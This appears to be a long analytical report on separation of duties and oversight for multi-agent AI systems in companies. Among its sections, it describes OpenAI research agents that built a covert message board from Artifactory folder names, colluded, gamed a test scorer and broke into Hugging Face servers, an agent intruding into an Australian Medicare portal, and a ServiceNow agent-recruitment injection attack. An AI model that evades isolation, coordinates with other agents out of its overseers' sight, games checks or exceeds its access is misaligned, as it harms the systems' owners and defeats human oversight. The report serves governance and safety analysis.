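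The remaining control is a complete log of the chain, including the messages agents pass on and their intermediate results. Reid and colleagues suggest also recording what each agent inferred from its input. In the example, that record would show that the matching agent treated an entry in the supplier file as evidence that the supplier was genuine, whereas three separate logs would show little more than three correct actions.

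Identities and logs would help an investigator trace the $4,800 payment to the email and look for other suppliers that arrived the same way, but they would not have stopped the payment. To prevent such a loss, the company needs narrower permissions or an independent approver.

### Agent discovery in ServiceNow's Now Assist

The arrows on a company's map can come from a product's default settings. ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' internal requests, such as calls to the IT help desk, and its AI features are called Now Assist. In November 2025, AppOmni, a security company, reported on a function that lets Now Assist agents find one another and hand over tasks, even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. Agents that a customer deployed to the same channel joined one team by default, and other agents on the team could discover them.

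Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, showed that a user with few permissions could get a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one, which could then read or change records the user had no right to see. This worked even with ServiceNow's protection against malicious instructions switched on during his tests. By default, the agents had the permissions of the person who started the task, not the user who wrote the harmful instructions. Each agent might have passed a separate access review.

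ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). The reply is defensible, since customers can change the settings and many want agents that help each other. But AppOmni notes that agents often end up on the same team without users realising it. An administrator may publish two agents without knowing that this connects them. ServiceNow's customers therefore need to read the settings when they draw the map, because a list of the workflows they designed will omit such connections.

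A researcher demonstrated this attack, and AppOmni's report names no company that suffered one. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classes the demonstration as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni sells a tool that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its main recommendations don't require the tool. Customers can require a user's approval before agents run powerful functions, and can put agents into separate teams by task. AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams only limit the damage from a successful attack.

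### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, two named executives of an American public company may have to answer for a weakness in its payment process. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, and it applies to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The Act has no special rule for AI, and the executives have the same duties when an agent is involved.

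Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

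Section 404 requires management to assess these controls every year and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. The controls include those that prevent or promptly detect unauthorised payments large enough to materially affect the accounts, so the assessment covers the three agents if enough money passes through them.

A material weakness is the most serious grade of problem. It is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its accounts. If a company has even one material weakness, management cannot report that its controls are effective. A significant deficiency is less severe but still important enough that the people who oversee financial reporting should know about it.

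The definition depends on what could happen, not just on the size of the first false payment. Suppose the company in the example makes $40 million a year before tax. Auditors often take about 5 per cent of that figure, here $2 million, as a starting point for what is material. About 417 false invoices of $4,800 each would reach that amount. Clerks would need weeks to process that many and would probably notice something, whereas agents might pay them all in a day. Other controls also count, so if managers compare spending with their budgets every month and would spot the extra bills, the problem may be only a significant deficiency. The definition's reference to a combination of deficiencies is useful here because each agent's shortcomings may look trivial alone.

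The people who run or test a control are usually the first to identify a weakness in it. Finance staff then judge how serious it is, and the auditor forms its own view. The two executives must disclose any significant deficiency or material weakness to the audit committee, and the auditor must report in writing any it has identified. National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* says that at larger companies the audit of internal controls sometimes reveals such problems.

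The process is most likely to fail at the start. An engineer may discover that one email can drive all three agents but file it as a routing bug, so nobody in finance assesses it. A company can prevent this by sending finance a copy of every fault report about an agent that handles payments.

Agents may also weaken an informal source of warnings. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of public companies, interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, discussions of fraud focused on whistleblower hotlines as a key way to detect it, and participants were increasingly concerned about fraud that uses technology. If agents replace clerks, fewer employees will see individual payments and be able to report an odd one to the hotline.

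Many companies may soon no longer need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The opinion is now generally required for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require it only of companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of reporting history. The SEC estimates that this would exempt about 81 per cent of reporting companies, though they make up only about 6.5 per cent of the total float, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Management would still have to assess the controls, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Three-Part Proposal In Support Of Capital Formation* (2026). In *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027.

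Most of investors' money would stay in companies that get an outside opinion on their controls. But a smaller company's audit committee would have to rely mainly on the company's own managers and internal auditors to discover what its agents' permissions allow in combination.

### Guidance from COSO, the PCAOB and NIST

Most American public companies assess their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting and finance associations. On 23 February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying the framework to generative AI, as Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* records. The voluntary guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), covers agents under "workflow orchestration" and warns that the way they route work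 can create hidden conflicts of duties. It recommends simulating routing changes before they go live, requiring several people to approve them, and counting the conflicts that occur.

These are sensible measures, but COSO leaves companies to work out how to trace one request through several agents. Its example of a routing failure is an audit file that went to a junior employee because of a wrong label, which is a simpler problem than the false contractor. Its sample entry for an AI-use inventory rates an invoice-reading tool as moderately critical. That rating may be right for the tool alone, but not if a payment agent acts on what the tool reads. COSO does ask companies to record each tool's dependencies on other systems, and they could use those records to draw the arrows for the path test.

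COSO also wants companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. In the payment example, an engineer who can rewrite all three agents' instructions indirectly controls all three duties, even if she never handles an invoice. She belongs on the map as a requester, as does anyone who can raise the $5,000 limit for invoices without a purchase order.

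The guidance is most specific about evidence. By COSO's definition, management relies on AI when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. A manager who approves an entry after looking only at the AI's match is relying on it, unlike one who repeats the match for every item or a sample and documents the review. A company that relies on AI must keep a record of the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it dealt with exceptions. Budget managers who approve on the basis of the matching agent's summaries alone would therefore be relying on the agent they are supposed to check.

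The PCAOB is at an earlier stage. Its board members told audit firms to expect guidance on AI governance, according to King & Spalding, a law firm. Early in 2026 it asked for public comment on its plans to 2030, including how auditing standards should change as AI spreads in financial reporting. CalCPA, the association of California's accountants, notes that existing standards, most of them written before these tools, still largely govern AI in audits. PCAOB inspectors ask audit firms where they use AI, and sometimes learn where the firms' clients use it. An official told Accounting Today that this would continue in 2026. An audit committee can therefore expect questions about its company's agents before there is a standard for assessing them.

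The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, has gone furthest in treating multi-agent systems as a separate problem. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with one set for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions. Both were proposals for comment, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. The catalogue already contains a control for separation of duties, which the multi-agent version could extend from individual accounts to chains of agents.

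## Anthropic's shop experiment: an AI manager supervising an AI shopkeeper

Independent approvers take up a company's time. In the payment example, managers would have to confirm 2,000 invoices a month. A second AI agent would be a much cheaper approver. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something like this in a small shop in 2025. One agent ran the shop, and a second agent acted as its manager and approved about eight of every nine requests to treat customers leniently.

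### The shop and its agents

The shop began as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

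Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on 18 December, describes the second phase. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and got two colleagues:

- Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.
- Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and the two discussed business in a shared chat channel. In effect, Claudius was the maker and Cash the checker. Anthropic kept one important check for people by giving Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a human had to approve each purchase.

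| Measure | After Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Lenient requests refused | More than 100 |
| Lenient requests approved | About eight times as many as refused |

The fall in discounts is weak evidence that the manager worked, because a discount gives up only part of the price, while the refunds and credits gave up all of it. Anthropic doesn't give a total in dollars, so it is unclear whether the shop became less generous overall. The approval rate is also hard to judge, because nobody has published how many of the requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

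The shop started to make money. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic. It could also see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Claudius gave fewer unwise discounts, both because its instructions improved and because customers got tired of haggling. All of this happened around the same time as a change of model, so the report can't show how much any one change contributed.

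Cash was of little use when Claudius most needed a second opinion. An engineer proposed that the shop lock in a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. On another occasion, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for his preferred name for the CEO. Claudius then misunderstood the vote and announced that a member of staff had been elected CEO. Humans had to step in and restore Cash. An approver is supposed to be outside the requester's control, but here the requester had mistakenly announced a replacement for its approver.

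Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### Andon Labs' own store in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have reported a third phase, but Andon Labs opened its own store in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 spending limit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people and then failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

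The company's businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Luna may have chosen the stock poorly, but press coverage gives no figures for what the lead agent approves or refuses, so Project Vend is still the better evidence on supervision.

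### What a second check is worth

The value of a checker depends on how it handles the errors that its particular maker produces:

*P(error gets through) = P(maker errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the maker erred)*

In an invented example, a maker agent gets 2 per cent of payments wrong and a checker agent misses 5 per cent of those errors, so one payment in 1,000 goes out wrong (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). If the two agents share blind spots that raise the miss rate to 50 per cent, one payment in 100 goes out wrong (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). A company that makes 2,000 payments a month would then send out about 20 wrong payments instead of two, although its organisation chart would show the same two agents.

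The formula uses the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors. To estimate it, a company has to collect real mistakes by the maker, have people confirm them, and run them past the checker as if they were new. A company can easily measure the wrong rate by using planted errors instead. The checker may catch 95 per cent of those, but they include only the faults that people thought of.

Project Vend doesn't give either number. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and attributes this to their shared model. It also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, a manager built on another company's model might have been just as lenient, since other companies also train their models to be helpful.

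### The 60 per cent figure

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

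The 60 per cent is not a miss rate, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. A checker will get some of the maker's errors right, and catch them. Suppose the checker works out its own answer and approves the maker's only if the two match. Its miss rate is then:

*P(checker also errs, given that the maker erred) × P(same wrong answer, given that both erred)*

Kim and colleagues measured the second factor as 0.6. If the checker also errs on 20 per cent of the items the maker gets wrong (an invented figure), it misses 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, of the maker's errors. If it errs on 80 per cent of those items, it misses 48 per cent.

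The researchers also had models mark each other's answers. A model marked wrong answers as right when it had given the same ones, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underrated stronger models because it marked some of their right answers as wrong. A company that uses a cheap, weaker model to check a stronger one may therefore also block good work.

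The figure probably overstates shared blind spots somewhat. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even two unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had failed, and traced some of the agreement on a single "wrong" answer to flaws in the test. Multiple-choice exams also differ greatly from work such as handling supplier invoices.

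### Agents that go along with the group

Models can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. If they do communicate, a model can also abandon a correct answer because others disagree, which researchers call conformity. Reid and colleagues list these as separate failure modes, and they need separate remedies.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested conformity in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. When the peers were unlabelled, the models gave up their own answer for the peers' answer in 13.3 per cent of trials.

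They then told the model that the peers belonged to its own group or to another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "blue" and "green". In some trials, an extra peer dissented and gave the correct answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | No dissenter | Dissenter from the model's own group | Dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
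| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models resisted wrong answers from the other group better than those from their own, but apparently not because they checked them more carefully. They resisted "green" peers even though the label meant nothing. When a member of the other group correctly dissented, models became more likely to follow their own group's mistake.

These effects are fairly small. In the 1990 experiment from which this one was adapted, people conformed 32 per cent of the time when peers had no group label, 58 per cent when peers were from their own group and 8 per cent when they were from the other. Asking models to reason step by step cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the groups' influence. Many working agents already reason before they act, so 6.7 per cent may be the better estimate for them.

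A good checker also has to accept correction. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how readily six simulated peers could mislead or correct each of four small models. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, that rose to 62.9 per cent. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose much less, from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

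Part of that gap may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. The models also differed widely when facing six wrong peers, with one giving up 95.5 per cent of its right answers and another 18.4 per cent. All four models are small by current standards, and *CONCAT* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models conformed less.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that instructing models to stick to their own judgment makes them reject correct peers as well as wrong ones. Instead of giving a checker such instructions, it seems better to record its verdict before it sees anyone else's, and to send disagreements to a person. Conformity is probably a bigger worry for panels of agents that discuss a decision than for an ordinary approval step, where the checker faces a single maker rather than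 seven unanimous peers.

### Whether different models help

An analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that buying the checker from a different vendor would modestly reduce shared blind spots. On the 71-model leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On the larger leaderboard, the difference was about 7 points, and a shared base architecture added nearly 8 more.

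More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies agreement of about 74 per cent for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A business that buys the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

Using models from different vendors also did not help the agents in the AI Village that searched for the nonexistent list of 93 contacts. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they did have different weaknesses, according to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment. OpenAI's o3 made up facts more often than the others, including a budget and a phone. The other agents tended to believe these claims and write them into their memories.

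Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the search took eight hours of running time. The episode shows that a team of different models can agree on something false when its members treat each other's claims as evidence. It can't show that mixing models is useless, because nobody ran the same event with four copies of one model.

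There is some evidence that mixed groups disagree more. Fortune (2026) describes simulated societies in which agents voted on proposals. Agents in an all-Claude society approved 98 per cent of them, while those in a mixed-model society disagreed the most. But societies that ran only on Gemini or only on Grok also disagreed a good deal, so the choice of model may matter as much as the mix. More disagreement also doesn't mean better decisions. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models followed the wrong majority most often when the correct dissenter was labelled as belonging to the other group, which is the arrangement closest to adding one outside model to a uniform team. However, the experiment varied only the peers' labels and did not combine real models from different vendors.

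A checker from another vendor is worth paying for if it misses fewer of the maker's actual errors. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers. A director told only that the company uses two vendors learns very little about how well the control works.

### Fixed rules and outside records

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgement. In the shop, Cash set the minimum margin of 50 per cent in a chat message to Claudius. If Anthropic had put that limit into the checkout software, the software would have refused a lower price however persuasive the customer was. Software could also refuse a refund larger than the original payment, or a second refund for the same purchase. A weekly cap would have to cover discounts, refunds, credits and gifts together, since the shop came to give fewer discounts but more refunds and credits. A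 list of authorised managers that Claudius couldn't edit would have kept Cash in charge during the confusion over the election.

A fixed rule adds another factor to the formula, and flattery doesn't change which wrong payments it misses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one payment in 100 is wrong and gets past both agents, and that a rule blocks 80 per cent of those. Then one payment in 500 is wrong and still gets through.

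Outside records work similarly. A bank statement can show whether a customer paid, and a physical count can show whether the stock is there. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments*, a software vendor's summary, describes a camera system the team used to verify the shop's transactions. Such records are a useful check only if the agents can't write to them. Agents could write to both the contact file in the AI Village and the supplier file in the payment example.

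Logs of what agents did are useful for the same reason, provided the agents can't alter them. An agent can often catch a false memory by checking its action log, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After several rounds of summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given. A company can have ordinary software compare important claims with the log, for instance by checking that a contact list contains any contacts.

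Rules and records work best for facts that a program can verify. No price limit would have caught the onion contract, and Reid and colleagues name law as a field where only a qualified person can check the work. A rule that sent unfamiliar kinds of contract to a human could still have helped. It would also delay some good deals, which is a drawback if the company bought the agents to move quickly.

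## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack: coordination nobody ordered

The two agents in Anthropic's shop discussed business in a chat channel that Anthropic had set up. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI built their own channel, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but staff had seen agents using a similar channel weeks earlier.

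Most of the public evidence comes from two reports released on 26 August. OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The METR researchers reconstructed what the agents did from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's response to the attack was outside the researchers' remit, so the account of who knew what inside the company relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

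### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with fewer safeguards than customers get.

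All the agents could install software from Artifactory, a shared store of packages. The permissions they needed for this also let them create folders there, and other agents could read the folders' names. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started using folder names to ask for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

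The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the board over the next few days (all times are UTC):

- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them.
- Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in.
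- That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and the agents began to spread through the company's systems.
- At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

By then, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

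Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the automated scorer worked than in the test answers, which early accounts assumed they wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed an answer key. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

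METR's explanation is better because it accounts for why the agents kept going when they could already produce the flags. It isn't certain, because the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The attackers also copied private test data, which fits either motive.

### Why these were not 700 separate faults

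The motive helps explain why the agents worked together. The answer to one task would mostly help agents with that task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would help them all. Some agents therefore risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Others looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to agree.

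The attack also spread through shared discoveries. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that Hugging Face's servers would reveal files. Participation then rose to over 90 per cent. Most of these agents could take the credentials and the method from the board instead of finding them themselves.

Some agents managed others. One called PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. No person had set up this delegation chain. Once the attack began, other agents took over as coordinators and divided the work into "lanes". The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, with words such as HOLD and VETO, though these rules sometimes broke down in conflict.

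The attack involved more than coordination risk, since many of the agents plainly exceeded their permissions. OpenAI's later reviews found that individual agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during training. Testing one agent could have revealed that tendency, but not how quickly one agent's discovery would draw in hundreds of others. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

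Companies that buy agents would normally run them with more safeguards. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments its commercial setup made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the test. This is OpenAI's estimate for its own product, and a business running thousands of agents would still face some risk. But the estimate is a good reason not to treat the attack as a forecast of what office agents will do.

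### The assumptions behind separation of duties

The assumption that failed most clearly was that collusion is risky for those involved. The agents had no jobs to lose, and recruiters could point out that an agent that had already seen its flag improperly had no score left to protect. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Asking others to join was easy, and nearly all of those asked agreed.

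The agents' judgement wasn't independent either, because most of them ran on the same model and followed one another's requests. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent description. When METR had an AI agent review this behaviour, the reviewer suggested that it might be less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. Those agents were part of the attack, so their approval was worth nothing as a control. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, which is a serious weakness in a reviewer.

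The assumption that the actors were distinct was weak from the start. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same Artifactory credential, so nobody could tell from the account name alone which agent had acted. Test runs weren't fully isolated from one another either. On 19 July, an agent based on a different model found digital keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to make itself an administrator.

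The path test from the payment example would have helped here if someone had put Artifactory on the map. The map would have shown arrows to and from the store for each agent, with no independent approver in between. A list of the communication tools that OpenAI had officially given its agents would not have included Artifactory.

### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack

Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

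A week later, Artifactory crashed under the agents' heavy use. Responders then found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and replaced it with a fresh copy. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance at the time. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had started a new board.

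At Barings, the auditors' warning reached people with the authority to act. At OpenAI, some of the warning signs seem not to have reached people at that level. One team had seen a message board in May, and responders had linked another board to a suspicious test run in June, but the leaders handling the July crash did not connect these facts. The connection was harder to see at the time because the agents were taking a hacking test, so some suspicious activity was normal, and an improvised message board may have looked like a curiosity. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

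OpenAI also didn't recognise its own agents' work when the attack became public. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer, asking whether its data were affected. It discovered the connection only after agents attacked its own infrastructure and set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials from its own investigation.

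| Date | Decision | Who took it, according to OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the test run continue after an alert | On-call response staff |
| 5 July | Take the compromised Artifactory offline | OpenAI, after responders investigated |
| 7 July | Resume the cybersecurity tests | OpenAI, with nobody named |
| 16 July | Disclose the attack | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Start stopping the ExploitGym runs | Incident responders |
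| 20 July | Inform Hugging Face of the link | OpenAI, after responders found the credentials |
| 21 July | Attribute the attack publicly to its own agents | OpenAI, with nobody named |
| 25 July | Stop training and using the research model and models derived from it | OpenAI, with nobody named |

OpenAI adds that the teams working on the response reported regularly to executive leadership. The report identifies by role the people who let the run continue in June, but not whoever approved the restart on 7 July. The restart was arguably the more important decision, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a system meant to help contain them.

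### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI's later decisions affected much more than the one test. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported on 19 August that the company was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models. A week later, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still pausing some work on models and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI released Astra in early September. Later that month, it paused training again and, according to Reuters, shelved the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

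According to the August report, OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and grade them by severity. It will also specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. When automated monitoring finds a worrying sign, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

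Under this last rule, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue the run on 27 June. Instead, they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tuned its monitoring after it knew what to look for. The rule will also interrupt harmless work, and people who have been paged for many false alarms may get quicker at finding reasons to dismiss one.

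### What is public about the board

Two bodies above OpenAI's engineering teams review safety. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety independently of management.

OpenAI says its investigation and remedies have been "subject to review" through these established processes. The August report does not say when the committee first heard about the message board or the attack, what it asked management to do, or whether it had any part in the pauses. The committee may have been active in private. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів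 відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. There may be legal reasons for saying little, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

According to the same TechCrunch report, the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. That power may have been of little use in July. According to the August report, the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype never intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) records that OpenAI initially described it as a "pre-release" model. METR did not have scope to check whether the prototype would have contributed to commercial models in less direct ways. Other companies could easily have the same gap if a committee approves the launch of agents but is never told about pilots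 and internal tests.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined both the board and the committee on 9 September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the public can verify little of the committee's behavior or results. Whether directors must do more to stay informed depends partly on their legal duty of oversight.

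### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion by an OpenAI agent took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. The reports describe a single agent, so this case, like the Kiro outage, isn't an example of coordination risk. It is useful here because documents tabled in the Australian parliament give dates for what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists those dates in Australian time.

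OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

On 1 September, between those two dates, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister. Nobody raised the intrusion, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It isn't public whether Altman knew. Either the company had failed for almost three weeks to tell him about an intrusion into a foreign government's system, or he knew and decided to say nothing.

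OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the incident nine days after the email. Part of the delay therefore occurred within the government, although a call to a senior official would probably have shortened it.

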